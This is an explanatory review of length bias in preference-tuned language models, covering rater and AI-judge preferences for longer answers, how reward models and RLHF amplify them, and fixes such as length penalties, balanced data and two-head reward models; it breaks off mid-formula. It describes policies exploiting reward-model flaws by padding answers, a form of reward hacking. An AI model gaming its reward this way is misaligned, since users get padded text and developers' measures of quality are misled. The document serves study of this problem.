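# Length bias in preference-tuned language models: removed by training or controlled for in evaluation?

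## What is length bias, and what would count as removing it?

Length bias is a judge's tendency to score a longer answer higher when it is no better than a shorter one. Suppose someone asks a chat model for the capital of Australia. One answer is "Canberra." Another is a paragraph that restates the question, names Canberra, remarks that many people guess Sydney, mentions the federal parliament and offers further help. Both answers are correct and the person wanted only the name, but a length-biased judge scores the paragraph higher.

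The judge may be a person or an AI judge, a language model asked which of two answers is better. Developers use such judgements to train chat models, and models trained this way began to write more. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among the model's faults. Needlessly long answers take users longer to read and cost operators money, because a model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Length is also easy to count, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, rates length bias easier to detect and mitigate than a bias such as flattery. Length bias is therefore a well-measured test of whether developers can train out a known side effect of preference training.

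### How preferences become a training signal

After pretraining, a language model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers fine-tune it on example answers to produce the starting model for later training. They then collect preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labeled with the answer a rater preferred. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine answers per prompt, so one ranking could yield up to 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Random disagreements average out over many thousands of labels, but a bias shared by most raters remains, such as a slight preference for longer answers.

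The next step turns the labels into scores. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and makes the probability that answer A beats answer B a logistic function of the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean an even chance of winning. A one-point lead means a 73% chance, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

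A reward model is a language model with a new final layer that outputs this score as a single number. Training adjusts the model until the answers that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. For each pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's choice, so a confident wrong ranking produces a large loss.

The labels record which answer won but not why, so a reward model can learn to reward any feature that correlates with winning. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that in pairs of technical answers from Stack Exchange, where upvotes decided the winner, the longer answer won 59.6% of the time. A reward model whose only input was which answer was longer would fit those data best by scoring the longer one about 0.39 points higher. Actual reward models use the whole text, and some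 of that lead may reflect better answers, but length is a simple feature and rewarding it lowers the loss.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Developers also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty grows as the policy gives its answers a higher probability than the starting model would. Developers add it because the reward model learned from answers like the starting model's, so its scores become unreliable for very different text. The penalty restrains all kinds of drift and does not target length specifically.

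Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known formula that gives the ideal policy for any reward and any strength of drift penalty. That policy is the starting model with its probabilities shifted towards high-reward answers. They inverted the formula so that any policy implies a reward for each answer, which depends on how much more probable the policy makes that answer than the starting model did. DPO adjusts the policy directly on the preference pairs until these implied rewards match the raters' choices under the Bradley-Terry model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models earn high scores without doing what the scores were meant to measure, report that DPO still shows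 similar length shortcuts when training runs far enough.

### Four places where length can matter

People use "length bias" loosely for several faults that separate measurements can tell apart.

| Place | What can go wrong | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| The rater | A person or AI judge marks the longer of two equally good answers as better | How often the longer answer wins |
| The reward model | Length raises the score by itself | The correlation between length and score among answers to one prompt |
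| The policy's output | The model writes text that the request does not need (verbosity) | Answer length, against the starting model's or against what the question needs |
| The evaluation | A benchmark ranks wordier models higher | How far a model's result moves when it receives an instruction to write more or less |

Singhal and colleagues followed one dataset through most of this chain: WebGPT, a collection of human-labeled long-form answers to open questions. Raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. In the reward model they trained on those labels, length and score had a correlation of 0.72 across answers to the same prompt. After reinforcement learning against that reward model, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes the same pattern more generally, citing earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight length skew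 in the preference data.

Each stage learns from the one before, so correcting length bias early sometimes reduces it in the final model, but not always. Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length gap. On the Stack Exchange data, this broke the link between length and reward, and the trained model wrote shorter answers than the one it started from. On RLCD, a set of machine-generated dialogues, the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT the correlation disappeared, but the reward model lost most of its usefulness, as its accuracy at predicting raters' choices dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%.

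The team also tried changing the reinforcement-learning step by strengthening the drift penalty, rescaling the reward or removing very long outputs from training. On WebGPT, these changes cut the average answer from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128, compared with 100 for the starting model. Answers still grew during training in every successful run on all three datasets, because the reward model had not changed and longer text still earned higher rewards.

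Correcting for length in an evaluation happens after the model has produced its answers, so it doesn't change them. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from researchers at Meta and New York University, objects that length penalties in benchmarks do "not fix the problem at its source". That is right about the direct effect, but Lambert points to an indirect one. When a benchmark stops rewarding chattiness, developers lose a reason to train for it, and shorter, useful models can win. How much that incentive achieves depends on what else developers are training for. Conversely, if a developer succeeds in training a concise model, it will fall in the rankings on any leaderboard whose judge still favors length.

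The same kind of AI model can label the preference data and later grade the trained model. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) notes that GPT-4 as a judge is also biased toward verbosity, and that the bias therefore spreads wherever such a judge does the scoring. If one biased judge does both jobs, extra length will be scored as progress, and neither the labels nor the grades will reveal the mistake.

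### Why length is not simply an error

Some questions need long answers, and for many others no single length is right. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which could be answered in a few sentences, a few paragraphs, or several pages. The right length depends on context that the prompt leaves out, such as whether the user will hear the reply from a voice assistant or read it on a laptop, so a rater comparing two answers has to guess which length is right.

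Longer answers also tend to contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split an answer's quality into "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information, which usually grows with length. They had GPT-4 compare its own ordinary answers with altered versions. Answers repeated three times lost to the originals more often than they won, as did answers padded with broad, unrelated detail. Answers that covered the relevant points more thoroughly beat the ordinary ones, and deliberately concise answers did worse.

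These results rule out the simplest account, in which the judge rewards only word count, but they don't show that the judge is free of length bias. The paragraph about Canberra contains more true information than the single word, but the person who asked had no use for the extra information. A judge that always favours the fuller answer will get such cases wrong even if it never rewards repetition.

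It can be hard to tell, even afterwards, whether an increase in length was worthwhile. Lambert cites Starling Beta, a 2024 chat model whose answers grew longer in preference training while it climbed ten places on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Lambert thinks the added length helped people. That may be true, but the evidence is votes, and voters may also have a length bias.

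The sensible target is therefore excess length at equal quality. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal most exactly, as "the absence of length-driven reward differences when answer correctness is held fixed", and explicitly does not aim for indifference to length in general. Its test uses grade-school mathematics problems, whose solutions can be lengthened without becoming less correct. Each problem has a wrong answer, a concise correct answer (171 words on average) and a verbose correct answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. If it does so more often when the correct answer is verbose, it has a length bias. If it does so less often, it has been overcorrected and now favours brevity at the expense of correctness.

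The test can hold quality fixed because arithmetic answers can be checked. Quality is harder to hold fixed for advice or an essay, so claims that a response is too long depend on someone's judgement of what the reader needed. Still, aiming for indifference to length in general does measurable harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two techniques that weakened the link between length and reward also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters had preferred the longer answer.

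### Removed, or controlled for

If developers had removed the bias, three kinds of measurement would show it. Judges and reward models would not score an answer higher for padding. This is the minimum, since padding wastes the reader's time and arguably deserves a lower score. Models would answer in a word or a sentence where that is enough and at length where the question calls for it. Quality would also hold up on a measure that does not itself reward length, which has to be checked because a developer can shorten any model's answers by making them worse.

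*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports a similar result in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, doubled its average answer length on a chat benchmark from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With a reward redesigned to discourage needless length, the average stayed at 1,178 tokens while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Preference training evidently doesn't have to make answers longer. But the flat average shows only that training added no length overall. The starting model may already have been wordy, and the average doesn't show whether easy questions got short answers.

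Controlling for length bias in evaluation discounts length in the scores but leaves the answers as long as before. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) is a clear example. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The paper uses the judge's existing choices to estimate statistically what the judge would prefer if both sets of answers were the same length. This adjustment raised the win rate of one version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, from 15.8% to 30.2%. That version overtook models with long answers, though no model's answers had changed.

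Either outcome can also occur without the other. Shorter answers do not establish that the bias is gone, because a developer can get them by instructing a finished model to be brief, without making the reward model any less biased. A reward model that passes the padding test also does not establish that users have less to read, because the policy may have learned to write long answers from the examples in its first fine-tuning.

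## Why do people and AI judges prefer longer answers?

A judge may prefer a longer answer because it tells the reader more, or because its length makes it look thorough. Both reasons lead to the same vote, but an experiment can separate them by changing the length while keeping the content fixed, or by making the longer answer worse in a way the judge should notice. Much of the evidence about human raters comes from studies that do neither.

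### What OpenAI asked its raters to value

In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that length partly explained why people preferred their model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*). To limit the effect of length, they kept only posts whose human-written summary was 24 to 48 tokens long, but their models still learned to write longer summaries than the human ones. Raters preferred the larger model's summaries to the human ones about 70% of the time. The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted each choice from which model or person wrote each summary and the ratio of the two lengths. Setting the lengths equal in the regression lowered the figure to about 65%. Differences in length also explained about a third of the model's lead over a model of the same size that had learned only from example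 summaries.

The raters had some reason to favour length. OpenAI's instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, and being short and to the point came fifth. When raters scored qualities separately, the scores for coverage (how much of the post's important information the summary kept) correlated closely with the overall scores. In a summary of 24 to 48 tokens, ten more tokens can add another fact.

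A side experiment on news articles shows how hard it is to separate the effect of length from that of quality. On a seven-point scale, raters gave the first three sentences of an article 6.23 and the news site's own summary 5.54. The three sentences were about 50% longer than the summary. A regression estimated that they would have scored 5.68 at the summary's length, which attributes four-fifths of the gap to length. The researchers then read a sample of 143 comparisons. In 20 of them, raters had scored the opening sentences at least three points higher. Of those 20 summaries, 13 omitted a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. Leaving out the 20 cases would raise the summaries' relative score by about half a point, enough to close most of the gap. Removing the most lopsided cases would narrow any gap, so the half-point is only a rough guide. But the regression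 evidently attributed to length some of the raters' reasonable objections to bad summaries.

Another test comes closer to isolating a length bias. Labelers made small edits to improve existing summaries, and other labelers chose between the two versions without knowing which was edited. They picked the improved version 88.6% of the time when the edit had made the summary longer, but only 76.2% when it had made it shorter. Shortening edits may have been smaller improvements on average, which could explain part of the difference. The larger reward model trained on such labelers' choices showed a wider difference, picking the improved version 89.2% of the time when the edit added length and 66.0% when it reduced length (the paper's main text gives 62.6% for the shorter edits).

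Instructions to raters can apparently remove much of the preference for length. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a later OpenAI project, asked raters which summary made better use of its own length. Length then had an insignificant effect on judged quality. The project did not run the same comparisons without the instruction, and it capped summaries at between 128 and 384 tokens, so we don't know how much the instruction helped.

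Open-ended chat has no such cap, and the right length is much less clear. OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as "often excessively verbose" in its November post announcing the model, and gave two reasons. One was over-optimization, which means training so hard against a reward model that the policy exploits the reward model's mistakes. The other was a bias in the training data: "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". The post gives no figures, but "look" implies that OpenAI thought its trainers were responding at least partly to appearance.

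### When raters do not check the answer

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested this by making some of the longer answers wrong. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in six ways: correctly, with one minor factual error, with several minor errors, with several major errors, and in two grades of faulty English. GPT-4 wrote each kind of answer in about 100 words and again in about 50. Wu and Aji then checked the answers by hand and edited any that didn't follow the instructions. The major errors were obvious; one answer on coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day.

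Four sets of judges compared the answers in pairs: 377 crowd workers, 20 "experts" (people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country), GPT-4, and Claude-1, an early Anthropic model. Wu and Aji turned their choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Ratings start at 1000, and a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of about 64%.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
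|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

Crowd workers, experts, GPT-4 and Claude-1 all rated the longer correct answer above the shorter one. This is weak evidence of length bias, because the longer answer had room for more advice and "level of detail" was one of the judging criteria. The comparison between long wrong answers and short correct ones is more informative. Crowd workers rated long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct answers, which corresponds to winning about 58% of the time. Experts and both AI judges rated the short correct answers above the long ones with major errors. But GPT-4 and Claude-1 each rated long answers with several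 minor errors more than 100 points above short correct ones.

The crowd workers seem to have done little fact-checking. They rated a long answer 66 points lower when it had several major errors than when it had none, but rated a correct answer 121 points lower when it was half as long. Length is one of the few differences between answers that a judge can notice without checking facts.

Wu and Aji also asked judges to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. Neither version of the correct answer contained an error, so the two should have tied on accuracy, but crowd workers put the longer version 93 points ahead and experts put it 140 ahead. GPT-4 put it 42 points ahead on accuracy, compared with 386 on the single overall rating. Most of GPT-4's preference for length was therefore probably a preference for detail, which it had been instructed to value. The lead on accuracy is harder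 to defend, especially for the human judges. The experts' figures are shaky, however, because they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons in the first test.

An experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people take a longer explanation as a sign that the answer is right. The researchers showed 179 people a model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The explanations came in three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest gave no reasons, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". The researchers varied the expressed confidence separately, so that long explanations did not simply sound surer.

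People's confidence in an answer rose with both increases in explanation length, but they did not become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test moderately favoured no difference.

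This is a stronger test than most, because the answer did not change with the length of the explanation. The extra text added information, but not information that helped people with the task. Participants estimated probabilities and did not choose between answers, so we can only infer that greater confidence would win votes in preference data. Most participants also lacked specialist knowledge, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. On easier questions, or with expert readers, a fuller explanation might well expose a mistake.

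### Votes in ordinary use

Paid raters judge answers to other people's questions, often quickly, so people asking their own questions might not share their habits. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers people asking their own questions. Scale AI, which supplies training data, runs a chat application that occasionally shows users two anonymous responses to their own message and has them pick the one they prefer. About 60% of the participants had made three or fewer comparisons, and most prompts were conversational. The users' median age was 31 and 89% had a college education, so they don't represent the general public.

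Responses won 20% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens shorter than their rival and 67% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens longer. Users could also call a tie, which probably accounts for most of the remainder. Since 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 English words, these figures are weak evidence of whether people would prefer three paragraphs to two.

They are also raw rates, which mix the effect of length with any difference in quality between models that write more and those that write less. Scale AI separates the two with style control, which adds length, formatting and loading time to the regression behind its ranking, as the leaderboard Chatbot Arena had done with length and formatting. Users still favoured longer responses in that regression, but the report does not give the size of the effect. Adjusting for length alone moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth place to tenth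 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 rose from sixth to third.

Even the adjusted effect may not be a bias. The regression controls for each model's overall strength, but not for differences between its individual answers. If a model writes more when it has more useful things to say, its longer answers will win more often because they are better. In the same report, users also favoured responses that took longer to load. People are unlikely to enjoy waiting, so this result makes such hidden causes plausible. Scale AI suggests that users take a delay as a sign of deeper thought, but also warns that an unmeasured factor could explain the correlations with both delay and length.

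### Do AI judges favour length more than people do?

Developers wanted AI judges partly because they cost less than human ones. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) put the cost of a GPT-4 judgement at about five cents, a fifteenth of a published figure for a human judgement. They tested the 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so their experiments now matter mainly because they help explain how concern about length bias began.

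Saito and colleagues used one small model to generate 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a request for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 compared the answers in pairs, judging each pair in both orders, and they counted the result as a draw if its verdict changed with the order. When the lengths differed greatly, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. They point out that this doesn't establish a bias, since the longer answers may have been better.

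They therefore compared GPT-4 with people, using Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a collection of paired conversations in which people had marked the more helpful one. GPT-4 usually agreed with them when they had chosen the longer conversation, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. They measured bias as the judge's disagreement rate when people chose the shorter text minus its disagreement rate when people chose the longer. The difference was 32.8 percentage points for GPT-4 and 42.8 for GPT-3.5.

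This measure exaggerates the difference between GPT-4 and people. Suppose two people each independently pick the longer answer 60% of the time. The second person disagrees with the first 60% of the time when the first picks the shorter answer, and 40% of the time when the first picks the longer one. The second person therefore scores 0.2, even though both favour length equally. People in HH-RLHF tended to choose the longer text, so part of GPT-4's 0.328 probably arises in the same way.

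Hu and colleagues found no such difference when they asked both people and GPT-4. Their 25 raters worked in the technology industry and knew language models well. They and GPT-4 compared concise and detailed answers with GPT-4's ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words. Concise answers won 10.8% of the time with people and 16.0% with GPT-4, while detailed answers won 61.6% and 65.8%, a gap of about 50 points for both kinds of judge. Concise answers from two other models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B, also won less often with people than with GPT-4.

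The two papers used different raters and texts, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Together they suggest that GPT-4 shared the human preference for longer answers, and that whether its preference was stronger depended on the humans and the task. Saito and colleagues describe two earlier results consistent with this. Zheng and colleagues padded list answers by repeating items, and found that GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded list more than 90% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it less than 10% of the time. Another team found that GPT-4 favoured shorter texts when grading summaries for faithfulness and coverage, mainly when it graded them one at a time. More recent judges also differ from one another. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five models tested favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. All five preferred a longer answer when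 it was genuinely more complete.

Saito and colleagues suggest that AI judges prefer longer answers because they learned from human choices to treat length as a shortcut. Existing preference data could have taught them this. Hu and colleagues found that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones in 14 widely used preference datasets, although some of the labels came from models rather than people. Neither team tested the explanation by training judges on different data.

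### Is the preference really for information?

Hu and colleagues offer a rival account, built on their split between desirability, which does not depend on length, and information mass, which usually grows with it. They treat the quality a judge perceives as the sum of the two:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

An entropy statistic computed from the text estimates information mass, the amount of information in an answer. Repeating the answer does not raise this estimate. On this account, judges who pick the longer answer usually do so because of the information in the extra words.

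To see how far the preference for longer answers goes, researchers had GPT-4 answer the same 805 instructions in five length bands, then compare each set with its ordinary answers.

| Length requested (words) | Average length (words) | Information mass | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 364 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 414 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 435 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 447 | 71.2% |
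| 800–1,000 | 913 | 456 | 67.0% |

The win rate rises with length up to about 700 words and then falls, although the information mass keeps growing. A judge that rewarded only length, or only information, would not produce that fall. Hu and colleagues attribute it to lower desirability, for example because very long answers are less consistent. They may be right, but they did not measure desirability separately in these length bands. They define desirability as the probability that the judge accepts the answer, so almost any loss that information cannot explain can count as lower desirability. Their explanation would be more convincing if an independent measure of consistency had predicted the length at which the win rate starts to fall.

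The information statistic also doesn't account for what the reader needs, and the paragraph about Canberra had the same problem. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 chose an answer of about 600 words that discussed context, language and potential harm, while the human raters chose a much shorter one.

Their practical proposal, AdapAlpaca, does not depend on the theory. It replaces AlpacaEval's single set of baseline answers with five, one for each length band in the table, and compares a model's answer with a baseline answer from the same band. A 500-word answer is therefore compared with one of 400 to 600 words, so neither can win by being several times longer.

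Matching lengths this way lowered the win rate of GPT-4's detailed answers from 65.8% to 55.4% and raised that of its concise answers from 16.0% to 28.4%. It also brought the verdicts of GPT-4 and the human raters closer together, to an average difference of about one percentage point, compared with three to five points on AlpacaEval. Concise answers still lost heavily, perhaps partly because the bands are so wide that the lowest can pair a 50-word answer with a 190-word one. The request for brevity may also have made the answers worse in ways unrelated to length.

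The same comparison gives an estimate of how much of the improvement from preference training comes from length. Hu and colleagues tested Tülu 2, a family of open chat models, before and after DPO, which lengthened the average answer from about 200 words to about 280. The training raised win rates on both benchmarks, but by less when lengths were matched. For the smallest model the gain shrank from 4.7 percentage points to 3.2, and for the largest from 8.3 to 7.0. On this evidence, length accounted for between a sixth and a third of the apparent improvement, and the rest came from other changes that the judge preferred. The upper end is close to the third that Stiennon and colleagues found with human raters and very short summaries.

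Hu and colleagues use their human results to criticize the length-controlled win rate, the statistical adjustment introduced by Length-Controlled AlpacaEval. It gave GPT-4's concise answers a win rate of 35.2%, compared with 10.8% from human votes, and they treat the difference as an error in the adjustment. It is an error only if the human votes are the right standard. If people are also biased toward longer answers, as Wu and Aji's crowd workers were when they preferred long wrong answers to short correct ones, an evaluation that corrects for length should produce different results from theirs.

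## How did reward-model training lengthen answers, and which changes shortened them?

A slight preference for longer answers does little harm in a single comparison, but reinforcement learning can amplify it until answers are twice as long. Singhal and colleagues traced how this happens by training the same small open model, Llama-7B, on WebGPT, Stack Exchange data and RLCD. The preference labels came from people in WebGPT and from upvotes in the Stack Exchange data. In RLCD, a model wrote both replies in each pair, and the reply written with an added instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" was automatically labeled as the worse one.

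For each dataset, the team trained a reward model, then used it to train the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They measured progress by having a panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, choose between the trained model's answers and the starting model's.

| Measure | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
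| Correlation of length and reward among answers to one prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before and after training (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained at similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

### What the gain in reward consisted of

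Average reward rose on all three datasets after training. The policy may have written better answers of the same length, or longer answers that the reward model scored higher. To separate these effects, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the average reward rose within each bin. On WebGPT, the rise within bins accounted for only 2% of the total gain, and the rest came from a shift toward longer answers.

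The 2% figure for WebGPT is rough because, after ordinary training, few answers were as short as the starting model's, so few length bins contained answers from both models. A run with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model produced more overlap and a share of 15%. The 53% figure for Stack Exchange may be too high, because the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit and the trained model had little room to gain by writing more.

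The team then dropped the learned reward model and rewarded length alone:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

This reward is highest when an answer hits the target length and falls as the answer gets shorter or longer. Policies trained on it beat the starting model about as often as policies trained with a real reward model. On WebGPT they did so with answers averaging 118 tokens, about half as long as those from the policy trained with a real reward model.

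A control suggests that the simulated annotators weren't just counting words. Sampling eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest gave WebGPT answers of 141 tokens, but these won only 48% of the time, so length-only training must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty was responsible. The starting model is unlikely to produce repetitive padding, so the penalty discourages it, and the policy has to reach the target length with more descriptive text. When they removed the penalty, the length-only policies wrote longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD but won only 53% and 51% of the time.

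The result points mainly to a weakness in the reward models. The WebGPT reward model, trained on nearly 20,000 human comparisons, did little better than a target length, at least according to these annotators.

### From a slight preference to doubled length

The labels alone don't explain the size of the effect. WebGPT's labels showed the weakest preference for longer answers, yet its reward model's scores tracked length most closely. The difference seems to depend on what each reward model could learn besides length.

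Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs of answers through several passes of reward-model training and recorded the gap between the two scores. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, which means that the model never learned to separate the two answers reliably. When the gap was large, the longer answer usually had the higher score. The model's most confident mistakes were overwhelmingly on pairs in which the shorter answer was the preferred one. Length therefore accounted for much of the variation in the scores because other features contributed little. A correlation of 0.72 between length and score means that length accounts for about half of the variance (0.72² ≈ 0.52) in the scores of answers to the same prompt. The correlation can be that high even when each extra token adds very little reward, if other features also add little.

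Reinforcement learning then applies those scores repeatedly. Each batch of answers is longer on average than the last, but the longer answers within it still score higher, so the growth continues. Optimization amplifies even a slight preference, such as a rater picking the longer answer 56% of the time, because that preference pushes in the same direction at every step.

Growth stops when the drift penalty outweighs the reward for more text, or when answers reach a length limit. A simplified calculation shows how far they can grow first. For a reward r and a drift penalty of strength β, the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that the reward depends only on length and rises by a for each token, and that the starting model's answer lengths follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The average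 length then grows by

a × s² / β

If the average answer starts at 100 tokens, with s = 30, a = 0.005 and β = 0.04 (the value that Singhal and colleagues used), it grows by about 110 tokens. With this value of a, an answer 100 tokens longer than its rival gets a reward 0.5 higher, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 62% chance of winning. Training on raters who favour the longer answer only 62% of the time at that gap therefore roughly doubles the average length.

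Tripling β reduces the growth in this example to under 40 tokens. Growth also fell when the team tripled β on WebGPT, from 130 tokens to 20, although real training stops short of the ideal policy and real lengths don't follow a neat bell curve.

Training lengthens answers only if the reward model tends to score longer ones higher. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness labels, where a brief refusal is often the safest reply. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and training a language model with it did not lengthen the answers.

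### Charging for length

Since the reward model in effect pays for tokens, the simplest remedy is to charge for them. Singhal and colleagues tried a length penalty of this form:

R′ = R + (1 − length / N) × σ

One length penalty leaves the reward unchanged for an answer of the starting model's average length and subtracts one running standard deviation of the rewards from an answer twice that long. On RLCD, it cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the penalized policy won only 44% of comparisons with the policy trained without the penalty. On WebGPT and Stack Exchange, training failed because the reward never rose. If nearly all of a reward model's signal comes from length, as on WebGPT, a penalty that cancels length may leave the policy with little to learn from.

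The team's other changes to the reinforcement-learning step, such as the stronger drift penalty, also lowered win rates. On Stack Exchange and RLCD, the policies that trained successfully with these changes won 41% to 46% of comparisons with the ordinary policy. On WebGPT, they won 45% to 49%. The simulated panel may share annotators' bias towards longer answers, which could explain some of the drop.

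A win rate alone can't show which method is better if the judge may favour longer answers. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) therefore trained policies under many settings, plotted each policy's score against its average length, and compared the best scores each method reached at the same length.

They also used a plainer length penalty:

R′ = R − α × length

Here α is a constant that the developer tunes. Removing the correlation between reward and length exactly would mean tracking how the two vary together, and this relationship changes throughout training as the policy's answers change. The plain penalty worked better than Singhal and colleagues' experience would suggest. At a given length, penalized policies generally scored higher than unpenalized ones.

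Other adjustments were less dependable. A stronger drift penalty prevented long answers by keeping the policy close to the starting model, but scores fell. Capping very high rewards helped at some thresholds and blocked useful learning at others. *ODIN* reports no simple rule for choosing such settings. This is a practical objection to fixing the problem at this stage, because each new reward model may need its own compute-intensive search.

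### Taking length out of the reward model

A length penalty leaves the reward model's mistake in place and pushes against it. Several teams tried to correct the scores themselves.

The simplest attempt changes only the training data. Singhal and colleagues added pairs that rank a rejected answer to the prompt above a preferred answer to a different prompt. These pairs teach the reward model to check whether an answer fits its prompt, which it can't judge from length. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.43 on RLCD, with no loss of accuracy. On WebGPT, the resulting policy's answers averaged 139 tokens, compared with 230 after ordinary training, and its win rate against the ordinary policy was 49%. On RLCD, however, answers were longer than after ordinary training, averaging 112 tokens compared with 94. A weaker correlation therefore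 doesn't guarantee shorter answers, since a policy can still exploit any remaining reward for length.

Their best result came from the length-balanced Stack Exchange data. The resulting policy averaged 148 tokens and beat the ordinary policy 57% of the time. Removing length bias can therefore improve a model, at least where the data contain other features a reward model can learn.

**A second expert for length.** Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained two reward models together and multiplied their outputs:

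combined score ∝ main score × second score

The main model had 7 billion parameters and the second had 560 million. Both trained on the same pairs, but the second had a higher learning rate and random noise added to its text, so that it could learn crude features such as length but not much meaning. When the second model already predicts a rater's choice from length, the combined prediction is right and the loss is small, so training does little to push the main model toward the same shortcut. After training, the team discarded the second model and used only the main one to train the policy.

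On prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, ordinary training lengthened one policy's average answer from 513 to 689 (probably characters, since the team capped answers at 512 tokens). The new method lengthened it to 586, preventing a little over half of the growth. In a small sample, human raters preferred the new method's answers to the ordinary policy's 57% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. For two other starting models, ordinary training had added at most 35 to the average length, so there was little growth to prevent.

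The reward model's correlation with length fell only modestly, from 0.39 to 0.30 in the most biased case, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not necessarily eliminate the bias. Nothing in the training makes the second model learn length in particular, which is the method's weak point. In a test with models of up to 7.1 billion parameters, the largest second model predicted raters' choices 66.7% of the time and the main one 67.5%. Always choosing the longer answer would match raters' choices about 58% of the time on a test set drawn from the same Anthropic data, so a second model that large must have learned signs of quality as well, and these are lost when it is discarded.

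**Two heads, one discarded.** *ODIN* makes the separation explicit. Its reward model has two output heads, which are final layers that each turn the same internal representation of the answer into a score. One score, r_Q, is supposed to represent quality and the other, r_L, length. During training, their sum has to predict the raters' choices, while an added loss separates them:

|correlation(r_Q, length)| − correlation(r_L, length)

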